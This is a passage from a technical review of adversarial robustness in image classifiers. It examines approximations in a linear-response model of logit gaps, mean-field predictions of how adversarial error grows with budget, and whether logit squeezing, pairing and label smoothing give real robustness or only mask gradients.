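Getting from the exact linear response to equation 9 takes a long list of approximations:

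- The derivation drops the terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. Seguin and colleagues say that a rigorous argument would have to show these terms are smaller than the linear one, and they take this for granted.
- Surrogate logits replace the network's own.
- A linear map replaces the network. For CIFAR-10 it has to fit 45,000 images with 3,072 weights per class, and in general no exact fit exists.
- The number $\lambda$ depends on the surrogate logits through the fixed size of the weights, but the model treats it as a constant.
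- The paper's Jacobian has an extra term, because the attacked image is also a row of $X$ and the derivative moves that row too. A real attacker changes the input and leaves the training set alone. The term involves one image out of 45,000 and then drops out of equation 8.
- Equation 8 omits all terms that combine two different training images.
- It replaces the loss slope $p - y$ by $\mathbf{1} - Ky$. For equal wrong-class logits this has the right direction, but it lacks a factor equal to the probability of each wrong class.
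- It omits the normaliser.
- Equation 9 averages over the attacked image's class.

Omitting the terms that combine different images can change the result a lot. If two training images are identical and have the same logits, the full sum contains four equal terms and the diagonal contains only two. If their logits are opposite, the full sum is zero, because a linear map cannot produce two different outputs for the same image, but the diagonal is still positive. For CIFAR-10, the omitted entries of $\Omega$ cannot all be zero. The matrix has 45,000 rows but a rank of at most 3,072, and a diagonal matrix of that rank would have at most 3,072 nonzero entries.

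Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give some idea of how well a linear map approximates a network's gradients. The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network for each size. A ridge map would spread each weight evenly over the copies of a pixel, so changing every pixel by a fixed amount would have the same effect at all sizes. But in the networks with little or no adversarial training, the summed loss gradient grew in proportion to the side length.

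Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had predicted this growth by estimating the Jacobian differently, from the random weights of untrained networks. Strong adversarial training removed most of the growth. In this respect, the ridge map resembles strongly robust networks more than standard ones.

### The missing normaliser

Only the last few of these approximations affect the claim about the square of the gap. If all logits double, the weights $B$ double (for a fixed $\lambda$), and $JJ^T$ quadruples, with or without the omitted pairs of images. But the normaliser also doubles, so in the exact formula the numerator quadruples while the denominator doubles, and the shrinkage doubles.

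Putting the normaliser back into equation 8 is a short calculation. The probability of each wrong class appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{shrinkage of } D = \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_\nu \Omega_\nu D_\nu^2}$$

So the correct shrinkage is the square root of the sum that equation 8 produces, apart from the constant $K-1$. This agrees with the general result $\varepsilon \|\nabla D\|_2$, because the square root is the length of the gradient of $D$ in this model. The normaliser appears in Seguin and colleagues' starting formula, but it cannot be part of the coefficients $\Omega_\nu$, which they describe as functions of the input images.

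Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the budget is 0.1, every training image has the same gap $G$, and the coefficients $\Omega_\nu$ are unrelated to class and add up to 1. Equation 9 then gives a shrinkage of $0.1\,G^2$, and the formula with the normaliser gives $0.1\,G/3$.

| Gap | Shrinkage, equation 9 | Share of the gap | Shrinkage with the normaliser | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
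| 3 | 0.9 | 30% | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 3.6 | 60% | 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 12 | 14.4 | 120% | 0.4 | 3.3% |

The three rows could describe a single network with its logits multiplied by 1, 2 and 4. This scaling does not change which perturbations fool the network, but according to equation 9, the attack flips predictions only in the last row. The formula with the normaliser gives the same result for all three rows.

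Equation 9 also fails to describe an attack without a normaliser. If the step were $\varepsilon \nabla_x L$, its length would depend on the network's confidence, because the loss is almost flat when the wrong classes have tiny probabilities. The shrinkage in the three rows would be 0.031, 0.009 and 0.0001, so large gaps would protect the network. The quadratic law appears only if one drops both the normaliser and the wrong-class probability.

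Seguin and colleagues call a network robust if the relative change in its gap is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. With the normaliser restored, the logit scale does not affect robustness by this criterion either.

The phrase "large gaps are more susceptible" could refer to the typical gap in the network or to the attacked image's own gap. In the restored formula, the typical gap determines the shrinkage and the image's own gap hardly matters, because the sum runs over the whole training set and the attacked image is only one of its 45,000 terms. The gap therefore shrinks by about the same amount for all images of a class.

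If that amount is 0.2, an image with a gap of 0.1 flips and an image with a gap of 6 does not. So within one network, images with larger gaps should be harder to flip, and Seguin and colleagues found this in their adversarially trained networks.

### A theory of small gaps

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) used the same linear response four years earlier, including the normaliser, to explain how the number of successful attacks depends on the budget. The theory requires only the Jacobian's average effect, not its formula.

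For one input, sort the logits so that $z_1$ is the largest, and let $\Gamma_j$ be the rate at which the attack changes the $j$-th largest logit per unit of budget. In the linear approximation, the $j$-th class overtakes the first at a budget of

$$\hat\varepsilon_j = \frac{z_1 - z_j}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}$$

and the smallest positive value over all $j$ is the budget needed to fool the network. Cubuk and colleagues computed this budget for every MNIST test image and compared it with the actual one. The agreement was close for images that needed only a small perturbation, and it became looser for the others.

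The rates $\Gamma_j$ differ from image to image. The theory replaces them by their averages over the dataset, a step that physicists call a mean-field approximation. It also assumes that the runner-up is the class that overtakes, which was true of more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50 on the 0–255 pixel scale. If $\gamma$ is the average of $\Gamma_2 - \Gamma_1$, an image with logit gap $g$ flips at about $g/\gamma$. The share of images that flip at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share with gaps below $\gamma\varepsilon$:

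$$P(\hat\varepsilon \le \varepsilon) \approx P(g \le \gamma \varepsilon) \approx \rho(0)\, \gamma\, \varepsilon$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps at zero. If 2% of images have gaps below 0.1, this density is about 0.2. With $\gamma = 5$, a budget of 0.01 flips 1% of images and a budget of 0.02 flips 2%. Doubling every logit would double $\gamma$ and halve $\rho(0)$, so the prediction does not depend on the logit scale.

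The error is proportional to the budget only if $\rho(0)$ is neither zero nor infinite. To show why it should be finite and positive, Cubuk and colleagues treat the logits of $K$ classes as independent draws from one distribution with density $P$ and cumulative distribution $F$. The density of the gap between the two largest is then

$$\rho(g) = K(K-1) \int F(r)^{K-2} \, P(r) \, P(r+g) \, dr$$

The integrand is the density for one logit at $r$ and another at $r+g$, times the probability that all the others are below $r$. The integral is positive at $g = 0$ because two independent logits can be almost equal. For ten logits drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\rho(g) = 10(1-g)^9$. About 9.6% of such draws have a gap below 0.01, and nearly twice as many, 18.3%, have one below 0.02.

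The same argument applies to the lower-ranked logits. The third-largest logit can be within a small distance of the largest only if the second-largest is too, so the density of $z_1 - z_3$ falls to zero in proportion to that distance. In general, the density of $z_1 - z_j$ near zero is proportional to $(z_1 - z_j)^{j-2}$.

### Testing the predicted growth of errors

Cubuk and colleagues measured adversarial error, which they define as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, at many budgets and fitted the power law $A\varepsilon^B$. The theory predicts $B = 1$, so doubling the budget should double the error. Besides FGSM and PGD, they tried the least-likely-class attack, which takes one step towards the class with the lowest probability and does not use the true label.

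| Data and networks | Attack | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard and adversarially trained | FGSM | 0.9–1.1 |
| MNIST, thousands of randomly chosen architectures | FGSM | 0.9–1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, a 32-layer ResNet | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels, on training images | FGSM | 1.2 |
| MNIST, a fully connected network | FGSM with an $\ell_2$ budget | 1.1 |
| MNIST, the same network | PGD | 1.3 |
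| ImageNet | least likely class | 1.8–2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | least likely class | 1.8–2.5 |

For FGSM and PGD, all exponents lie between 0.9 and 1.3. The network trained on shuffled labels had memorised random answers and could not generalise, yet its exponent was in the same range, so the effect does not depend on a network learning anything about the images' content. An exponent of 1.3 still departs visibly from the theory, because doubling the budget would multiply the error by about 2.5.

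The theory does not predict the exponents near 2 for the least-likely-class attack, which probably arise because this attack ignores the true label. When the top two classes are nearly tied, either one may be correct, so the attack turns some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. Adversarial error is the difference between the rates of these two kinds of flip. If both are about equally common near a tie, the contributions proportional to $\varepsilon$ cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. FGSM always pushes away from the true class, so its contributions do not cancel in this way.

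Measured logit differences agreed with the independent-logits calculation for the gap between the top two logits, which matters most. The density of that gap was roughly constant near zero in all the networks and datasets. For lower-ranked logits, the density fell to zero faster the lower the rank, as predicted, but the powers were usually not whole numbers. Cubuk and colleagues attribute this to correlations between logits, which the calculation excludes. For example, a network that gives an image a high cat score will often give it a high dog score too.

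### Where the theory stops working

At larger budgets, adversarial error levels off. On ImageNet, the power law held below a budget of 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, a twentieth of the usual 4. Even at 0.2, the attack lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 network, the law held up to a budget of 1, an eighth of the usual 8.

Adversarial training with single-step attacks helped ImageNet networks at budgets from 0.2 to 32 but made little difference below 0.2. At 0.2, a standard network, NASNet-A, had a lower adversarial error than two adversarially trained ones. A theory of this initial range is therefore of little use for predicting robust accuracy at the budgets that benchmarks use.

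Cubuk and colleagues also reasoned from the theory that if small gaps cause the errors, training that removes small gaps should help. To test this, they added a penalty on the entropy of the output probabilities, which rewards confident predictions. On MNIST, the penalty widened the gaps, left fewer of them close to zero, and raised accuracy under attacks that used the network's own gradients, but it did not change the exponents.

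However, the penalty did not significantly improve robustness against black-box attacks, a pattern that suggests gradient masking. The theory also gives a reason for caution, because the penalty can enlarge the gaps simply by raising the logit scale, which also increases $\gamma$.

An exponent of 1 is weak evidence for a theory about logits, because it follows from geometry alone. Bungert and Stinson (2022) analyse two-class classifiers in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can change the predicted class of every input within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so the vulnerable inputs form a thin strip along it. The error under attack equals the clean error plus $\varepsilon$ times what is called the perimeter.

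Bungert and Stinson proved that as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the perimeter converges, in a sense designed for minimisation problems, to a weighted length of the boundary. When the data have a continuous density, the weight is that density. Their proof does not use logits, so any classifier whose boundary runs through regions containing data should show roughly linear growth at first.

Later papers have rarely reported results at enough budgets to check the shape of this growth. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting the full curve of accuracy against budget, using attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each input.

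The mean-field step makes the much more specific prediction that the logit gap alone should rank a network's inputs by their distance from the decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested this on 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated each test image's $\ell_\infty$ distance with FAB, the AutoAttack component that searches for minimal perturbations, and compared the rankings by distance and by gap.

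Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 if they agree on half of them. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, so the rankings agreed on 84% to 93% of pairs. The gap also predicted which images an attack could flip at 8/255. In these 30 networks, a randomly chosen vulnerable image had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen robust one 93% to 98% of the time.

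The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods that directly enlarge the distance between images and the decision boundary. One method comes from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which distinguishes this distance from the logit gap. Such training may change the gradients by different amounts for different images, which would make the mean-field step fail, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not establish the cause of the low correlations.

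They suggest that the ranking works when the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the boundary. This is close to the assumption that $\Gamma_2 - \Gamma_1$ is the same for all images. For the two exceptions, they trained a small network that used the features of the second-to-last layer to predict the distance, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. These features thus contained information about the distance that the logit gap lacked.

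## Adding training errors to the calculation

In the 2021 model, an attack shrinks an image's logit gap by an amount that depends on the logits of all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. A training image reduces the shrinkage only if all its logits are close together, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, and at a realistic error rate the effect is about 10%. The algebra therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Seguin and colleagues, who conclude that errors with small gaps "serve to shield a model from large adversarial perturbations". Their conclusion would imply that the many training errors of adversarially trained networks help to explain why those networks are robust.

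### Splitting the sum

Equation 9 adds up one term per training image, which is the image's coefficient $\Omega_\nu$ times the contribution

$$C_\nu = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i<j}(z_{\nu,i}-z_{\nu,j})^2$$

A correct example with gap $G$ and equal wrong-class logits contributes $G^2$. In the model, a misclassified example has three different logit values, $\beta$ for the class the network chose, $g$ for the true class and $\psi$ for each of the other $K-2$ classes. Let $H = \beta - g$ and $U = g - \psi$. If the true class comes second, $H$ is the logit gap and $U$ is the true class's lead over the rest.

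One pair of logits differs by $H$, another $K-2$ pairs differ by $H+U$, and $K-2$ pairs differ by $U$. The contribution of an error is therefore

$$C_\times = \frac{H^2 + (K-2)(H+U)^2 + (K-2)U^2}{K-1} = H^2 + \frac{2(K-2)}{K-1}\,HU + \frac{2(K-2)}{K-1}\,U^2$$

Seguin and colleagues split the sum into correct and misclassified examples in their equation 10. With $e$ for the training error rate and the budget $\varepsilon$ written separately, it is

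$$\text{shrinkage} = \varepsilon\left[(1-e)\,\Omega_\checkmark G^2 + e\,\Omega_\times\left(H^2 + \frac{2(K-2)}{K-1}\,HU\right)\right]$$

Here $(1-e)\,\Omega_\checkmark$ is the sum of the coefficients of the correct examples, and $e\,\Omega_\times$ is the sum for the errors. The $U^2$ term is missing, so every part of an error's contribution has a factor of $H$ and goes to zero as the gap closes. If the term were included, an error whose top two logits are tied would still contribute $2(K-2)/(K-1)$ times $U^2$, which is $1.78\,U^2$ for ten classes.

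The missing term also affects the conditions for the formula. Seguin and colleagues use their threshold of 3.5 for $\beta$ to argue that every quantity in equation 10 is positive and that attacks therefore shrink gaps. The full sum needs no threshold because it consists of squares with non-negative coefficients.

### Which errors reduce the shrinkage

Suppose there are ten classes, every correct example has logits (8, 0, 0, ...), and all training images have the same coefficient. Each correct example then contributes 64 to the sum. The table gives the contributions of four kinds of error. Its last column compares a network that makes such errors on 19.6% of its training images with one that makes none. Seguin and colleagues measured this error rate in an adversarially trained network that they later used as a teacher. The comparison includes the normaliser, so the shrinkage is proportional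 to the square root of the sum.

| Logits of each error | Contribution, full sum | Contribution, equation 10 | Change in shrinkage, full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then nine at 0 | 64 | 64 | none |
| 1, then nine at 0 | 1 | 1 | −10% |
| 3 and 2.9, then eight at 0 | 15.5 | 0.5 | −8% |
| 8 and 7.9, then eight at 0 | 112 | 1.4 | +7% |

In the last two rows, the true class has the second-largest logit. Both kinds of error have a gap of 0.1, but one reduces the shrinkage and the other increases it. In Equation 10, both contribute close to zero.

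The whole logit vector therefore has to be flat compared with those of the correct examples; a small gap is not enough. When two tied classes lead all the others by $h$, the contribution is smaller than a correct example's only if $h$ is below about three quarters of $G$, or 6 in this example.

The contribution $C_\nu$ does not contain the training image's label, so a correct example with logits (1, 0, 0, ...) contributes 1, as does an error with the same logits. A training example with flat logits therefore reduces the sum by the same amount whether or not it is classified correctly. Errors would matter more than low-confidence correct answers only if their logits were flatter or their coefficients larger.

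At $\beta = 3.5$, the surrogate logits that Seguin and colleagues derive for an error are 3.5, 1.33 and eight values of −3.12. These give a contribution of 57, compared with 12 for a correct example with the same largest logit. If both kinds of example had $\beta = 3.5$ and 19.6% of the training images were errors, the shrinkage would be 31% larger than without errors. Equation 10 as printed gives each error a contribution of 22, which is still more than that of a correct example.

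The full contribution of a surrogate error is at least about 52 for every allowed $\beta$. It rises to 100 when the gap closes, at $\beta = 2.78$, because the true class and the chosen class are then both far above the rest. Surrogate errors reduce the shrinkage only if correct examples have gaps above about 7.2. These surrogates are not stationary points of the loss, so they are weak evidence about the errors of real networks, but they do not support the shielding claim either.

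### Whether real errors are flat

Confidence measurements give some information about real errors. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust networks were generally less confident in their wrong predictions, even on unmodified images.

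However, an error can have low confidence without having flat logits. Errors with logits (8, 7.9, 0, ...) and (2.3, 0, 0, ...) both have a confidence of 52%, but the first contributes 112 and the second about 5. Confidence also depends on the architecture. Grabinski and colleagues found two designs that gave unusually low confidence with either kind of training. One normalises the features and the last layer's weights, and the other combines three networks.

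Networks' errors suggest that a few classes often compete closely. For each class, Seguin and colleagues averaged the logits over all correctly classified images and ranked the other classes by these averages. Wrong predictions were mostly classes near the top of the ranking. The errors of standard networks often went to the first class after the correct one, while those of adversarially trained networks were spread over slightly more classes. A network that confuses cats with dogs may give both a high logit, as in the last row of the table. But the ranking does not show how far the logits of the competing classes are above the rest, so it is not enough to determine whether the errors reduce the sum.

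### How large the effect can be

The most favourable case for the shielding claim is an error with ten equal logits, which contributes nothing. If the correct examples all have gap $G$, the average error contributes $C_\times$, and all coefficients are equal, the presence of errors multiplies the shrinkage by

$$\sqrt{1 - e + e\,\frac{C_\times}{G^2}}$$

With $C_\times = 0$ and an error rate of 19.6%, the sum falls by 19.6% and the shrinkage by 10.3%. A perturbation must then be about 12% larger to flip a prediction. In the linear approximation, this is equivalent to reducing the attack budget from 8/255 to about 7.2/255.

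Such a small reduction cannot explain the robustness of adversarially trained networks. In Seguin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 41.5%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, reports results for a standard CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of 89.2%. Under the strongest attack at each budget, the network's robust accuracy was 55.6% at 1/255, 37.4% at 1.5/255 and 5.4% at 3/255, so it would be almost zero at 7.2/255.

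For a standard network to reach about 40%, the shielding would have to reduce the damage from an attack of 8/255 to that of an attack of about 1.5/255, an 81% reduction in shrinkage. With equal coefficients and perfectly flat errors, this would require over 96% of the training images to be errors.

The same paper also measured the average smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that fooled its networks, excluding images they already misclassified. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this average was 0.006 for the standard network and 0.024 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training made the required perturbation about four times as large, whereas errors that contributed nothing would raise it only from 0.006 to 0.0067.

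Unequal coefficients could make the effect larger. In the ridge formula, an image has a large $\Omega_\nu$ if its pixels form a pattern that is rare in the training set, and a network may well misclassify such images more often. If misclassified images had coefficients twice as large as those of correctly classified images, the reduction in shrinkage would be 18% instead of 10%. For the reduction to reach 81%, their coefficients would have to be about 110 times as large.

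Equation 9 omits the terms that combine different images, and these could instead remove the benefit. Suppose that each training image has many near-identical copies, and that 19.6% of the copies in every group have completely flat logits. A least-squares fit cannot give identical images different outputs, so it gives each group the average. All weights of the linear map, and the gaps it produces, are then 19.6% smaller than they would be without errors. This only changes the logit scale, so the same perturbations fool the map as before.

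### What the model leaves open

Seguin and colleagues predict that a network trained on unmodified inputs will not be robust if it fits its training data perfectly and has large gaps. But Equation 10 does not include how the network was trained. With the normaliser restored, the model would predict the same robustness for a standard network and an adversarially trained one once both fit the training set with uniform gaps, whatever the size of those gaps.

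In real networks, however, Seguin and colleagues found that the gaps on training images become similar to a standard network's late in adversarial training, yet the network stays robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially for 200 epochs and measured 48.6% robust accuracy at the end, eight points below its peak. The decline is in the direction the shielding claim predicts, but most of the robustness remained.

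Training errors also appear to be unnecessary in principle. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that sufficiently large networks can have almost no error on perturbed training inputs and still classify perturbed new inputs well. The proof requires well-separated classes and conditions on data quality and perturbation size. It constructs such networks directly, so it does not show that ordinary training would find them.

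Seguin and colleagues point out that the error rate in equation 10 is "not an independent free parameter", because the logits and labels determine it. A training image becomes an error only when its logits change enough for a wrong class to have the highest one. Whatever causes that change may also alter the gaps of correct examples and the network's gradients.

The model also does not explain why a network makes errors, because it takes each image's predicted class from a trained network. The errors could come from limited capacity, early stopping, wrong labels or adversarial training itself, and the formula is the same for all of these causes.

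Adversarial training could produce both the errors and the robustness without one causing the other. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found that on MNIST, adversarial training reduces both the logit gap and the "gradient gap", the corresponding difference between the logits' gradients. The paper attributes the smaller logit gap to the lower accuracy on attacked inputs, since less confident predictions then minimize the cross-entropy. If the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap, the network becomes more robust.

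## Testing whether small logit gaps make a network robust

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logit gaps than standard networks, but shrinking the gaps by other means gives little or no robustness. Seguin and colleagues expected robust networks to need smaller gaps, based on their model of large, fragile gaps, and they call smaller gaps "required to yield robust responses overall". But some of the robust networks they measured had large gaps on the training data. Other researchers have deliberately shrunk logits, and most of those networks failed under strong attacks.

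### Logit gaps after standard and adversarial training

Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adversarial training used ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, with all other settings the same as in standard training. They measured robust accuracy with the first two attacks of AutoAttack and confirmed on a few networks that the full suite gave similar results.

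| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, epoch 40 | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial, epoch 40 | 49.1% | 19.3% |

These are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, the gaps of the adversarially trained networks peaked at zero and few exceeded 5. The standard networks had much larger gaps, spread almost symmetrically around a high average. The largest logits differed in the same way. Standard training quickly raised them on all training images, while adversarial training raised them on only some, leaving a low average and a long tail of high values. The gaps differed similarly on CIFAR-100, although the standard networks' gaps were smaller than on CIFAR-10. Seguin and colleagues think this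 is because CIFAR-100 is a harder task.

The difference in average gap size means little on its own, because rescaling the logits does not affect robustness. The difference in the shape of the distributions is more informative, because rescaling cannot remove a peak at zero. An adversarially trained network therefore has many images whose gaps are tiny compared with its own average.

Standard and adversarially trained networks are also most confident about different images, so adversarial training does more than shrink every logit gap by a common factor. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence and compared the rankings of pairs of networks. They found that 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially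 trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

### Comparing images within one network

In Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rose strongly with the logit gap, while in standard networks it was zero at every gap size. So although networks with smaller gaps tend to be more robust, the images with smaller gaps within a robust network tend to be easier to attack.

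The first-order rule explains the reversal because it divides an image's gap by the size of the gap's gradient. The gradients seem to vary little enough within one robust network for the gap to determine the ranking, but they differ greatly between networks. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* reports that adversarial training shrank the gradients far more than the gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 networks attacked with FAB, adversarial training made the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation about four times as large. If the gaps in such a network fell to a fifth of their original size, the gradients would have to fall to a twentieth.

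The paper also tested the rule directly. It computed the ratio for every test image and compared accuracy under FGSM with the share of images whose ratio exceeded the budget.

| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 55.0% | 56.2% |
| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.1% |
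| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.7% | 95.3% |

The prediction is very accurate for the robust CIFAR-10 network but much too low for the robust MNIST network, where the perturbation budget is almost ten times as large. The CIFAR-10 result applies only to a single-step attack, since 20 steps of PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 45.8%.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its inputs rank in the same order by logit gap as by distance from the decision boundary. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack budget, some threshold on the logit gap separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones. Real networks are only approximately margin-consistent. In the 30 networks where the two rankings correlated strongly, a threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at a budget of 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust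 ones. In the other two, it flagged about 83% of the robust images, so it was nearly useless for telling the two groups apart.

These results depend on FAB's estimates of the distances, which can be too large. To check these estimates, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of correctly classified images that FAB placed more than 8/255 from the boundary. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

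The gap's ability to rank images by fragility did not depend on how robust the network was. A CIFAR-100 network with 19% robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.83, while a CIFAR-10 network with 68% had 0.73. The gap can therefore identify a network's most fragile images without indicating how fragile the network is overall.

### Robust networks with large training gaps

Seguin and colleagues' own training runs provide the clearest counterexample to the idea that robustness requires small gaps. The team cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. After epoch 100, the adversarially trained networks had large, nearly symmetric gaps on training images, much like those of standard networks, yet they stayed robust. The gaps on training images, on which the solvable model relies, therefore cannot explain why these networks were more robust than standard ones.

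Seguin and colleagues note that the gaps on test images stayed small and skewed, and take this as a sign that the networks were still robust. But small test gaps are unlikely to cause robustness, since attacks most easily flip the test images with the smallest gaps. A network that has overfitted its training set also tends to be less certain about new images, whether or not it is robust.

A simpler explanation for both the early and the late gaps is that small gaps are a by-product of how hard the attacked images are. If errors on attacked images keep the gaps small, as *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* argues, then they stop doing so once the network classifies the attacked training images correctly, and larger gaps then lower the loss. The network still makes many errors on new images, so its gaps there remain small.

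The ranking of images by gap might also get worse late in training. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that neural collapse, which gives all training images of a class the same features, could erase the differences between images that the ranking relies on. They add that real networks never collapse completely, and they measured their correlations on test images rather than training images.

### Shrinking the logits on purpose

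If small logit gaps caused robustness, a penalty on large logits could replace adversarial training, which takes several times as long. Researchers have tried label smoothing, logit squeezing and logit pairing for this purpose. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two images.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced two versions of pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The adversarial version pairs each image with its attacked copy, and the clean version pairs unmodified images with one another. Kannan et al. reported that adversarial pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% when the attacker knew the network's weights. Clean pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

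*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) showed that pairing also shrinks the logits. If an image and its attacked copy have logits $\gamma \ell$ and $\gamma \tilde\ell$ for some class, where $\gamma$ is a common scale, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\gamma^2(\ell - \tilde\ell)^2$. Its derivative with respect to the scale is $\gamma(\ell - \tilde\ell)^2$, so minimizing the penalty pushes $\gamma$ towards zero whenever the two logits differ. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding adversarial pairing to adversarial training cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02.

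Summers and Dinneen then trained on unmodified images with label smoothing alone, and accuracy under 10-step PGD exceeded 40%. When smoothing moved 0.75 of the label's probability to the wrong classes, the range of the logits fell from about 20 to about 1.2. For $c = 0.75$, the formula for the optimal gap gives $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Label smoothing therefore reduced the logit range roughly as much as the theory predicts, but whether it made the network robust depends on the strength of the attack.

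*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* found less benefit from using either penalty alone. On MNIST, networks trained this way had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Smoothing shrank the gradients, but it shrank the logit gaps just as much. Adding Gaussian noise alone to the training images gave at most 14% accuracy, but combining noise with smoothing gave up to 84%, compared with 93% for adversarial training.

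On CIFAR-10, combining squeezing with noise seemed to beat adversarial training. A network trained this way had 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The squeezed network was also more accurate on clean images, at 92.7% compared with 87.3%.

### What stronger attacks found

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet defence a few months after its publication. Under their targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class, the network classified only 0.6% of images correctly. In the results published with their code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time, with a budget of 16/255 on images of 64 by 64 pixels. According to *Adversarial Examples in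 Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the main problem with the original evaluation was that it used too few PGD steps.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all the penalties that Kannan and colleagues had proposed. They trained the logit squeezing and clean logit pairing networks with Gaussian noise, as the original paper had done. They then attacked 1,000 test images per dataset, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the latter twice the usual size.

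| Data | Training | PGD with default settings | More and larger steps | The same with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

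The strongest attack used 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, squeezing looked better than adversarial training when the attack used default settings, but under the strongest attack the adversarially trained network classified four times as many images correctly as the squeezed one.

Mosbach and colleagues' results may not apply to the networks in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, which were trained with heavier penalties. But that paper's own tests are consistent with those results. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with squeezing and noise, accuracy fell from 52.3% under 20 steps of PGD to 40.9% under 1,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that this is less robust than adversarial training.

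Its CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 37.1% under 7-step attacks to 26.0% under 200-step attacks, but stayed well above the 16.5% of an adversarially trained network. The comparison favored the first network because the adversarial training had used only two-step attacks. All the reported attacks on these CIFAR-100 networks also worked by increasing the cross-entropy, which can be a poor way to attack a network with small logits.

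### How small logits mask gradients

A small logit scale does not weaken FGSM or PGD just by making the gradients small. These attacks use only the gradient's sign or direction, and dividing both logits of a two-class network by ten does not change the sign or the direction.

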